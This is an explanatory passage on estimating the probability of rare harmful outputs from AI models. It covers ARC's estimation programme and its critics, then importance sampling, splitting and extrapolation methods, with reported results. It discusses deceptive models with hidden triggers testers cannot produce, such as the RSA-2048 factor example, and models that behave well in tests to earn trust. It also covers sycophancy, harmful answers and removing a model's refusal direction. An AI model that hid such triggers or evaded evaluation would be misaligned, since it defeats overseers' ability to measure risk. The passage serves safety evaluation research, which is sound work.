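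ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of 20 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, so the probability that all are active at once is 10⁻⁴⁰.

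A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate. Wu and Hilton note that with importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding inputs that cause a failure and training the model on them. The developer could train against an estimate based on activations even when nobody has found such an input, and in this sense lowering an estimated probability generalises adversarial training.

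ARC argues that the estimates would not need to be very accurate for this purpose. A model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident, so even a rough estimate could tell them apart.

ARC first proposed modelling the activations one layer at a time, using the distribution for each layer to calculate the distribution for the next. ARC also pointed out a case where this fails. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The output is always 1. But if the function is too complicated for the estimator to follow, it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and gives an estimate of 0.5. Avoiding this error requires a method that can recognise when two layers do the same computation.

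### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that the programme will become useful. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he says his biggest worry is whether the estimates work at all. He praises Wu and Hilton's experiments but calls them a negative result for ARC's methods, because QLD, the method based on ARC's ideas, performed worse than importance sampling. QLD did perform better than plain sampling.

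He also argues that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 1 in 5,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in (1/5,000)³ of prompts, or 1 in 125 billion. If the same prompts tend to have all three, the probability could be as high as 1 in 5,000. The true probability depends on what people write, which examining the model may not reveal.

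To show how hard the general problem is, he imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how to estimate their total probability.

Matolcsi thinks using the estimate only as a training signal is more promising than treating it as a real probability. But he expects it to be very hard to write down a distribution of realistic inputs that includes an unknown trigger. Training against a flawed estimate could also teach the model to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

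A deceptive model could also have a trigger that testers cannot produce. Matolcsi gives an example, which he credits to ARC's founder Paul Christiano, of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise when Matolcsi wrote. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication. Any distribution that testers write in advance would give the correct factors a probability so close to zero that even a perfect estimate would suggest no risk.

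### ARC's replies

ARC accepts that precise estimates are impossible in general. It usually answers that an estimate only has to use as much information as the model has. For example, the estimator needs to find a link between untruthful and unkind prompts only if the model's weights encode one. Matolcsi replies that he tried hard to understand what it means for a model to know such a thing and never succeeded. He adds that a model probably doesn't know how often it will misbehave by accident, so an estimate held to this standard would reveal little about ordinary failures.

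Hilton suggests describing the distribution indirectly when testers can't produce a trigger. They could specify "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros" without being able to find one, and the estimator might be able to work from that description. This could also cover the factors of RSA-2048, but only if the testers thought of that trigger. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that a model might expect an opportunity its testers don't know about, and ARC hopes to handle this by understanding the inputs as well as the model does.

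ARC researcher Mike Winer, giving his own view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), says that Matolcsi's criticism came before much of what ARC now considers central. Winer would allow sampling of real-world inputs. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, and nothing has shaped real-world inputs to look good to the model's developers, as training has shaped the model. An evaluator can therefore learn about the inputs from samples, provided the analysis of the model itself doesn't rely on samples.

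This answers Matolcsi's objection when the samples reveal how properties of the inputs are related, but in his example they may not. If each of the three properties appears in only two of 10,000 prompts, the sample contains almost no information about how often all three occur together, so the evaluator would still have to assume something about the tail of the input distribution. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem of real inputs, though he now considers it a set of well-defined technical questions.

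### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC now judges its methods by whether they can at least match sampling. It conjectures that, for any type of network, some algorithm can use a suitable description of the network's structure to deduce an estimate as accurate as sampling's in about the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It expects such algorithms to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to use.

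Such an algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's approach would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, unless the network's structure gave a reason to expect higher outputs. This rule is meant to stop a deceptive model from earning trust by behaving well in tests.

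In May 2026, ARC reported meeting this goal for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the network's average output without running it on any input. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, the variance and the covariance, from those of the layer before. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

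ARC also tested the algorithm on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs, it sometimes estimated a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling would produce no hits in 99% of such tests.

The full paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compares several methods of estimating the probability that an output exceeds 3. When the probability was below 1/N, ARC's algorithm did best, followed by a method that estimates the cumulants by sampling, and then one that fits a normal distribution to the samples, much like GLD. Plain sampling came last and did worse than always answering zero.

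Always answering zero can have a lower average squared error than sampling, because sampling greatly overestimates the probability when it finds a hit. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸ and we draw a million samples, about 1% of runs find a hit, and those runs estimate 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too high. The average squared error of sampling is then about 100 times that of always answering zero.

These results answer Matolcsi's doubt about whether the approach can work at all, but only for untrained networks. The algorithm starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it. In a trained network, more complicated departures can matter much more, and the algorithm would need to be told which ones to track. ARC hopes to identify them by following the network's training and recording structure as it forms. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial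 problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the research agenda an ambitious bet and plans to make it the main focus of the next six months.

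## Rare sampled outputs: reweighting samples from an altered model

When the elicitation probability p(x) of a single query is too small to count, an evaluator can apply importance sampling to the outputs. The proposal is an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour often, and each hit o gets the weight

w(o) = P(o) / Q(o)

where P(o) is the output's probability under the original model and Q(o) is its probability under the altered one. The altered model serves only as a source of samples, and the estimate describes the original model.

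Take the shop whose model has instructions not to reveal the discount code MAPLE. One possible proposal is the same model without that instruction. Suppose it writes "The discount code is MAPLE". The evaluator runs both models over the finished sentence and compares the probabilities of each token:

| Token | Original model | Altered model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| discount | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
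| code | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0022 | 0.185 | 0.0117 |

In 1,000 draws, the altered model would produce this sentence about 185 times, and 185 × 0.0117 / 1,000 gives the original probability of 0.0022. Other wordings that reveal the code have their own weights, and the total includes them too.

Both sets of probabilities must use the temperature under test.

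### Small differences multiply

An output's weight is the product of its token ratios, so small differences between the two models matter more in longer outputs. If the ratio is 0.97 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 0.97^200, or about 0.002. If another 200-token output has a ratio of 1.03 at each token, its weight is about 370. If both are hits, the second counts about 160,000 times as much as the first, and the estimate depends almost entirely on whether an output like it is sampled.

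Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws an evaluator needs. Let P* be the ideal proposal, which produces only hits, each in proportion to its probability under the original model. The number of draws needed is roughly

exp(KL(P*‖Q))

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln(P*(o)/Q(o)) over outputs drawn from P*. The result is sharpest when this logarithm varies little from one output to another. If Q is the ideal proposal, the divergence is zero and one draw is enough. If Q is the original model, the divergence is ln(1/p(x)), so the formula gives 1/p(x) draws, as we would expect for plain sampling.

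Suppose an altered model's divergence from the ideal averages 0.03 per token. The total divergence is 6 for a 200-token output, which requires about 400 draws, and 30 for a 1,000-token output, which requires about 10 trillion. If p(x) is one in a million, plain sampling requires about a million draws, so this altered model stops being useful at around 460 tokens.

The problem is harder for models that reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe, but did not test, a version of the estimator for these models in which the judge reads only the answer while the weight includes every token of the reasoning. An altered model would therefore have to stay very close to the ideal over what may be thousands of tokens.

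### Forms of the behaviour that the altered model misses

An altered model that produces many hits can still be a bad proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate two sources of error: too few hits, and hits with unequal weights. Their formula can be written as

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 + V)/r − 1]

where N is the number of draws, r is the share of draws that are hits, and V is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. Plain sampling has V = 0 because every hit counts for 1, but r is tiny. Altering the model raises r, usually at the price of a larger V.

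Suppose the shop's model states the code outright with probability 0.0002 and spells it out letter by letter with probability 0.0008, so p(x) is 0.001. The altered model states the code outright in half of its outputs but spells it out in only one in 100,000. For simplicity, suppose also that all hits of the same kind have equal weights. In 99% of runs of 1,000 draws, the evaluator will see about 500 outright statements and no spelled-out code, and the estimate will be about a fifth of the true value.

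Here V is about 32,000. Reaching a 10% relative error would take 6.4 million draws from the altered model, compared with 100,000 from the original.

The effective sample size rarely reveals the problem. It ranges from 1, when a single draw has all the weight, to the number of draws, when all the weights are equal (*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, 2020). In the 99% of runs that miss the spelled-out form, the effective sample size of the hits is about 500, the maximum possible. It drops to about 1 only if a spelled-out code appears.

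Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise warn against judging an estimate by the variance of its own sample. Even the true variance can make an estimate look worse than it is. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case where the true variance is infinite but the divergence, and therefore the number of draws needed, is finite.

An evaluator can still put a lower limit on the true rate. The estimates are never negative and average to the true rate, so by Markov's inequality the chance that an estimate is ten or more times too high is at most one in ten. A tenth of the estimate is therefore a 90% lower confidence limit on p(x), provided that the evaluator fixed the proposal before drawing the final samples. No similar rule gives an upper limit. A low estimate may only mean that the altered model rarely produces the form the behaviour most often takes in the original model.

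### Steering, mixing and switching back

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activations in a fixed direction, by an adjustable amount, as it generates text. A stronger shift makes the behaviour more frequent but also makes the altered model differ more from the original, so they use two techniques to limit the difference.

Mixing averages the two models' probabilities for each token. If the original model has a share α in the average, the ratio of a token's original probability to its mixed probability can't exceed 1/α, and the mixture can produce every output that the original model can. These limits multiply across tokens, so they do little to limit the weight of a long output. With α = 0.5, the limit for a 200-token output is 2²⁰⁰.

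With switching, the steered model generates the first few tokens and the original model generates the rest, so every ratio after the switch is 1. If the ratio is 0.97 for each of the first 20 tokens, a 200-token output has a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.002 if all 200 tokens were steered at that ratio. With α = 0.5 as well, no weight can exceed 2²⁰, about a million. Switching suits behaviours that depend on how an answer begins, such as complying instead of refusing. For a behaviour that develops late in an answer, an early switch may not produce many more hits.

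To choose the steering strength, the share α and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw outputs with many randomly chosen settings, have the judge find the hits, and weight each one.
2. For each candidate setting, calculate the probability Q(o) that it would give to every hit.
3. Choose the setting with the highest total of w(o) × ln Q(o).

Suppose the first step finds two hits, with weights 0.09 and 0.01. Setting A would produce them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.02, and setting B with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5. B produces hits more than twice as often, but the method chooses A because its weighted sum of log probabilities is higher (−0.18 compared with −0.36). A's sum is higher because A more often produces the hit that is more likely under the original model.

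The method estimates which setting has the smallest KL(P*‖Q), the divergence that determines how many draws the evaluator needs. The estimate uses only hits found in the first step, so a form of the behaviour missing from those hits doesn't affect the choice. Angell and colleagues also use a tenth of a benchmark's queries to choose one setting for all of them, and it may suit some queries poorly.

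### Results on harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful queries and five models for which they also had 10,000 plain samples per query. With 1,000 draws from the altered model, most estimates agreed with those from the plain samples. Overall, they report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and estimating probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. In another comparison, they detected a non-zero probability for more queries with 500 draws from the altered model than with 1,000 plain samples.

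They also tried ordinary queries that invite a bad answer, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts). One is about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. A judge model scored each answer for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit if both scores were at least 50 out of 100. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, for both models tested. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these queries.

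The evidence is weakest for the rarest behaviours. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain one hit on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out queries with no hits, so the lowest possible reference value is 10⁻⁴. If a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ stays in, its reference value is at least ten times too high, and a perfect estimate would look ten times too low. Even a reference value of 0.001 is uncertain by nearly a factor of two in each direction. (A footnote in the paper misprints the upper limit for this case. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give an interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018.)

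Some published estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4, are far too small for plain sampling to confirm. The true probability could be much higher if the original model gives a form of harmful answer that the altered model seldom gives. Angell and colleagues also use single-query estimates to study the effect of rewording and to forecast the risk from unseen queries, so errors in the estimates would carry over to those results.

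### An outside test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method of Angell and colleagues as a baseline in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. On harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 draws, the baseline's average estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods.

These errors may be due more to the altered model used in this test than to the method. For disinformation, the altered model gave harmful answers on 2.3% of draws, while the original model did so on 2.6%. Altering the model had not made the behaviour more common, so sampling from the altered model had no advantage. With the same number of draws, plain sampling would have had a relative error of about 19% in a single run.

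Liu and colleagues also had a small story-writing model continue a children's story and estimated how often the result was toxic. The altered model worked as intended, producing toxic text in 45% of draws, compared with about 1 in 80,000 for the original. The effective sample size was 747, which would suggest a relative error of about 4%. But across 40 runs, the spread of the estimates was more than twice their average, so a single run was much less reliable than the effective sample size implied.

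In another experiment, they built an altered model for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then used its samples to estimate how often the score reached lower thresholds. The rates are per 100,000 stories.

| Score that counts as toxic | Plain sampling, about a million stories | Reused samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3% too high |
| 4.5 or more | 6.6 | 5.3 | 20% too low |
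| 4 or more | 12.2 | 7.8 | 36% too low |
| 3 or more | 28.9 | 12.1 | 58% too low |

The altered model produced too few of the milder stories that count only under the lower thresholds. An evaluator who lowers a judge's threshold should therefore build a new proposal and sample again. Plain samples don't have this problem, since the evaluator can apply any new definition to them.

### Training a proposal without examples

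Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to find the steering direction, and hits to choose the settings. If the behaviour occurs once in a billion outputs, an evaluator may have neither. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, instead trains a copy of the model to use as the proposal. The score that guides this training is informative even when no output is a hit.

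Most of their tests ask how likely an output is to contain a particular token. The score is the average log-probability of that token at each step of an output. It rises whenever the token becomes more likely, whether or not the token appears. Training alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the current copy and adjusting the copy's weights to increase

score − λ × divergence from the original model

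The setting λ balances how often the copy produces the token against how stable the weights are. If λ is too low, the copy concentrates on a few ways of producing the token and the estimate is too low. If λ is too high, the token stays rare. The best value changes during training, so the program adjusts λ after every batch, raising it when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowering it when it rises above. When training ends, the evaluator fixes the copy and draws new outputs for the estimate.

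The divergence is KL(Q‖P), the reverse of the direction that determines how many draws are needed. Yang and colleagues chose it because it can be estimated well from a batch of the copy's outputs. The quantity V depends most on outputs that the copy rarely produces, so an estimate of V from a batch will usually be too low, especially when the copy covers the behaviour badly.

The divergence penalty cannot restore forms of the behaviour that the score leaves out, so Yang and colleagues recommend a score that is too broad over one that is too narrow. For example, to estimate how often an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, an evaluator could score the delete command alone. In some samples the agent would issue the command without first gaining permissions, but these would only waste computation. A score that rewarded one particular way of deleting data could leave the others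 out of the estimate.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They could check the rarest events using a shortcut that works when the event is the appearance of a single token. While a model writes an ordinary output, it computes the target token's probability at every step. The sum of these probabilities, up to the point where the token appears or the output ends, has an expected value exactly equal to the probability of the event. Every output therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. With about a million outputs, the relative error was 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, which would most likely not have occurred in that many plain samples.

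The table compares Iterative Unalignment with plain sampling on GPT-2 Small. The target is to have 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. The single-token rows show averages over ten events, and each of the other rows covers one event.

| Event | Probability | Reduction in draws after training | Reduction in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token output | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
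| One token, 50-token output | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 times | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "people" in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 times | none (2.4 times more) |

For the 50-token outputs, the whole process took about 37 minutes of processor time per event, compared with an estimated 25 days for plain sampling. For single tokens in the same range of probabilities, it was more than 800 times faster than plain sampling at all three output lengths tested, even with stricter accuracy targets.

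Training a new copy of the model saves computation only when the event is rare enough that plain sampling would take more. At a probability of about 10⁻⁴, where Angell and colleagues report good results from steering, training a new copy took more computation than plain sampling. Each trained copy in these tests also covered only one event after one fixed prompt, so an evaluator with 313 queries might have to train 313 copies or show that one copy works for all of them.

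A factor of ten is a loose target, and the measure excludes the worst 5% of runs. With only 128 draws after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 on average. That accuracy could still be enough to distinguish a failure expected once a day from one expected once a year.

### From rare tokens to harmful answers

The token experiments show that a trained proposal can raise an event's frequency by a factor of more than a million while keeping the weights usable across many outputs. The same token can appear at any position and after many beginnings, so finding one way to produce it would not have given accurate estimates. The sampled outputs in which the event occurs also read like ordinary text. One output containing "the", "was" and "village" continues the prompt as "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself."

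Harmful behaviour is harder to handle than a single token. The ideal score for a token is obvious, and the model already computes it. Nobody has an equally good score for deception or dangerous advice, which can take many forms with no words in common. Many of the rarest tokens in the tests are odd strings such as "RandomRedditor", and raising the probability of one string is a simpler change than making a whole answer harmful. Even in the token tests, performance fell when the event required three tokens, and fell further when they could come in any order.

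The outputs were also only 10 to 50 tokens long, whereas a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Yang and colleagues found no collapse across that range, but this doesn't show how weights would behave in a long answer or a passage of reasoning.

Finally, a program can check for a token without error, but a judge of harmfulness may wrongly flag some outputs. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, an evaluator who drew enough samples to measure the flagged rate accurately would overestimate a true probability of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of about 10,000.

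Yang and colleagues also tested a profanity classifier, which is closer to a safety judge because many different words can trigger it. On GPT-2 Small, at the strictest threshold, Iterative Unalignment needed 64 draws after training, while plain sampling needed about 35,000. But the classifier only adds up a score for each word, and the event's probability was about 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the result does not show whether the method works for very rare harmful answers. They say that finding realistic, rare events that can be verified is a research topic in itself.

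## Rare sampled outputs: splitting and extrapolation

Reweighting gives unreliable estimates when the altered model rarely produces a form of the behaviour that the original model favours. An evaluator can avoid this risk by drawing every token from the original model and using more computation on partial outputs that look likely to lead to the behaviour. The evaluator can also measure the rate on altered models, where the behaviour is common, and extrapolate to the original model.

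### Copying promising beginnings

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a 1996 method for simulating proteins, applies splitting to outputs while the model is still writing them. The original model starts N outputs, each with weight 1/N. At several checkpoints, the program pauses and does the following:

1. It sorts the partial outputs into groups according to how likely they seem to end in a hit.
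2. It divides the N places about equally among the groups.
3. It fills each group's places by drawing from the group's partial outputs in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same one repeatedly and may drop others.
4. It shares the group's total weight equally among its places.

The original model then continues every output to the next checkpoint. When all the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the hits.

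Suppose the shop's model is again writing 100 outputs, each with weight 0.01. At the first checkpoint, 95 are about something else and 5 have begun to explain how discount codes work. The program replaces the 95 with 50 outputs of weight 0.95 / 50 = 0.019, and the 5 with 50 outputs of weight 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. At the second checkpoint, 4 of the lighter outputs are close to revealing the code. Their total weight is 0.004, so the program replaces them with 50 outputs of weight 0.00008, and the other 96 with 50 outputs of weight 0.01992. If 10 of the lightest outputs go on to reveal MAPLE and no others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.00008 = 0.0008. Plain sampling with 100 outputs can't give an estimate between 0 and 0.01, and if the true rate were 0.0008, 92% of runs would include no output that reveals MAPLE.

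### Why the grouping cannot bias the estimate

Let v(y) be the probability that the original model, continuing from the partial output y, ends in a hit. Now consider the sum

S = Σᵢ wᵢ v(yᵢ)

over all the partial outputs. At the start every output is empty, so S equals p(x), the elicitation probability.

Continuing an output can raise or lower its v, but the average change is zero, because v already averages over every possible continuation. Copying and dropping also leave S unchanged on average. In a group with total weight W and n places, each place receives output i with probability wᵢ/W and carries weight W/n. The expected contribution of the whole group is therefore

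n × (W/n) × Σᵢ (wᵢ/W) v(yᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ v(yᵢ)

which is what the group contributed before. Both n and W cancel, so any grouping and any division of places will do, provided that the program uses only information available at the checkpoint. At the end, v is 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else, so S is the estimate, and its average over many runs is p(x).

The grouping affects precision. Redrawing a group adds a variance of (W²/n) × V, where V is the variance of v within the group. The added variance is zero if all the members have the same chance of ending in a hit. A poor grouping leaves some future hits among the heavy outputs. In the example, one heavy output that unexpectedly revealed the code would raise the estimate from 0.0008 to about 0.021.

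### Gains over plain sampling

Liu and colleagues tried several groupings on the toxic-story test from the previous section, in which a small model continues a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet. About 1 in 80,000 continuations is toxic. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 outputs. The table shows how many plain samples per Weighted Ensemble output would give estimates with the same spread across runs.

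| How the program grouped partial outputs | Plain samples per output |
|---|---|
| Activations from layer 4, then toxicity score | 2.16 |
| Activations from layer 3 and the final layer, then toxicity score | 2.02 |
| Activations from layer 3 alone, then toxicity score | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The toxicity score measures how toxic the text already is, so after only a few words it is a weak predictor of how toxic the story will become. The model's activations are more informative at that stage, which is why the best versions group by activations until the eighth checkpoint and by score afterwards.

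Even the best grouping only halves the number of outputs needed, and an evaluator would not know in advance that layer 4 works better than layer 3 for this story. Across their story tests, Liu and colleagues found the average activation in the final layer comparatively reliable. A single run also remains imprecise, since the standard deviation of the estimates with the layer 4 grouping was about 1.5 times their average. As with the steering method, the effective sample size (752) did not reflect this imprecision, in this case because it does not account for copies that share a beginning.

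The alternatives did worse on this prompt. The spreads that Liu and colleagues report imply that one draw from the steering method of Angell and colleagues was worth 0.62 plain samples, and one draw from twisted sequential Monte Carlo was worth 0.47. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies and drops partial outputs, but it uses a score that predicts how each will end, usually from a separately trained model. Yang and colleagues tested a version that doesn't need this extra training. On ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, and the copies crowded onto a few high-scoring beginnings.

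On harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the averages of five Weighted Ensemble runs differed from the reference rates by 14%, 16% and 26% for three categories, which was closer than either alternative. But the reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to estimate by counting plain samples. Averages of five plain-sampling runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

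Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. In the earlier test of reused samples, the steering method's estimates fell 58% short when the toxicity threshold dropped from 5 to 3. Weighted Ensemble's estimates, with grouping by layer 4 activations and then by score, were within 4% of plain sampling at every threshold. Its weighted outputs, like plain samples, represent everything the original model writes.

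Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals, while grouping by the judge's score requires only a service that will continue a partial output. In the cabinet test, though, grouping by the judge's score was less efficient than plain sampling.

### Random walks through whole outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method that edits finished outputs. The program starts with an ordinary output, cuts it at a random point, and has the original model write a new ending. For outputs of a fixed length, it accepts the new version with probability

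min(1, exp(λ × [s(new) − s(old)]))

where s is a score that rises as an output gets closer to the target behaviour, and λ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. If the new version scores 2 points lower, the walk accepts it 82% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 14% of the time at λ = 1. In the long run, it visits each output o in proportion to P(o) × exp(λ s(o)). The original model wrote both endings, so their probabilities cancel from the acceptance rule. The evaluator therefore needs only completions, from a service that will continue a given beginning.

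The program runs walks at several strengths, raising λ gradually, and pools the results with some ordinary samples. To recover the original probabilities, it gives each output the weight

1 / Σⱼ [aⱼ × exp(λⱼ s(o)) / Zⱼ]

where aⱼ is the share of the pool that came from strength λⱼ. The constants Zⱼ make each distribution sum to one. Nobody knows them in advance, but neighbouring strengths produce overlapping sets of outputs, which allows the program to solve for all the constants together.

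The experiments estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They measured readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Plain sampling and the random walks each generated roughly 400 million tokens. The walks reached readability scores well beyond those in the training data, at estimated densities orders of magnitude below what plain sampling could detect. Some of the extreme outputs were barely language, such as a story that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. No independent figures exist to check the estimates for the most extreme scores. When the walks ran for twice as long, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

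Yang and colleagues later tested the method on tokens whose probabilities they had measured precisely. They ran it on GPT-2 Small with 10-token outputs, ten strengths from 0.1 to 1, and 128,000 outputs per token. The score was the target token's average log-probability.

| True probability | Share of sampled outputs with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
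| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The method recorded no hits for any token rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the walk's small steps, which can make it hard to reach isolated outputs that contain the token. The strengths may also have been too low, since Yang and colleagues did not tune λ for each token, and the walks made the first token only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary outputs and the second 5.8 times. Either way, a walk can pass the standard convergence check without ever having found the behaviour.

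### Extending a line from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the model they are testing, such as an earlier one with less safety training. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed using such a version to estimate rates that are too low to count, with a method they call Logit Path Extrapolation. At every token, the program blends the logits of the two models:

blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit

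The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. Pernice and Aranguri noticed that once the rate of harmful answers is below about one half, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. So they measure the rate on blends where harmful answers are common enough to count, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose the rate is 32% at α = 0.60, 10% at 0.65, 3.2% at 0.70 and 1% at 0.75. It falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so extrapolating to α = 1 gives 0.01 × 10^(−2.5), or about 3 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter this far from the measured rates. A fitted slope 10% too shallow would make the estimate about twice as high.

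The program starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with 10 outputs at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then raises α back towards 1, with up to 100 outputs at each step, and stops at the first step with no harmful answers. This stopping rule can flatten the line. If the true rate at a step is 0.3%, 100 outputs contain no harmful answer 74% of the time, and the program leaves the step out. Otherwise the measured rate is at least 1%, more than three times too high.

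Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. To make the less safe version, they removed the model's internal direction that produces refusals. They took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, kept those that drew no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. They then measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs.

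The 30-fold saving applies only to separating the two groups. AUROC, the measure used, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group with harmful answers gets a higher estimate than one from the group without. It does not measure how accurate the estimated rates are, and would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The groups are also uncertain near the boundary, since a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 can easily produce no harmful answer in 100,000 attempts.

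The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler used the less safe model as its proposal. A blend closer to the original model might have been a better proposal.

### A rate and a slope from one batch

Reichherzer and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using a related method called Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). It suits failures that fine-tuning has made rare. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. For each possible next token u, the difference

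d(u) = ln P_M(u) − ln P_N(u)

shows how much less likely fine-tuning made that token. ALE amplifies the failure by adding a multiple of this difference to M:

ln P_α(u) = ln P_M(u) + α × d(u) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. At α = −1 this is N, at α = 0 it is M, and above 0 it moves beyond M, usually making the failure more common still.

To choose the α at which to measure, the program generates a small batch of outputs at each α in a range and computes how far each amplified model has moved from M. This needs only token probabilities, so nobody has to judge the outputs. The distance grows as failures become common and levels off when nearly every output fails. The program uses this curve to estimate the range of α over which the logarithm of the failure rate still rises linearly. It then generates all the outputs to be judged, 1,024 in the main tests, at a single α near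 the top of that range.

A line needs a slope as well as a point. Logit Path Extrapolation gets its slope by measuring several points, whereas ALE calculates it from the failures at one. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs:

R(α) = Σ P_α(o), over every o with B(o) = 1

When α changes, the proportional growth of this sum is the average of the proportional growth of its terms, with each term counted in proportion to its size. Sampled failures already occur in these proportions, so a simple average over them gives the slope:

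d ln R(α) / dα = average of d ln P_α(o) / dα over sampled failures

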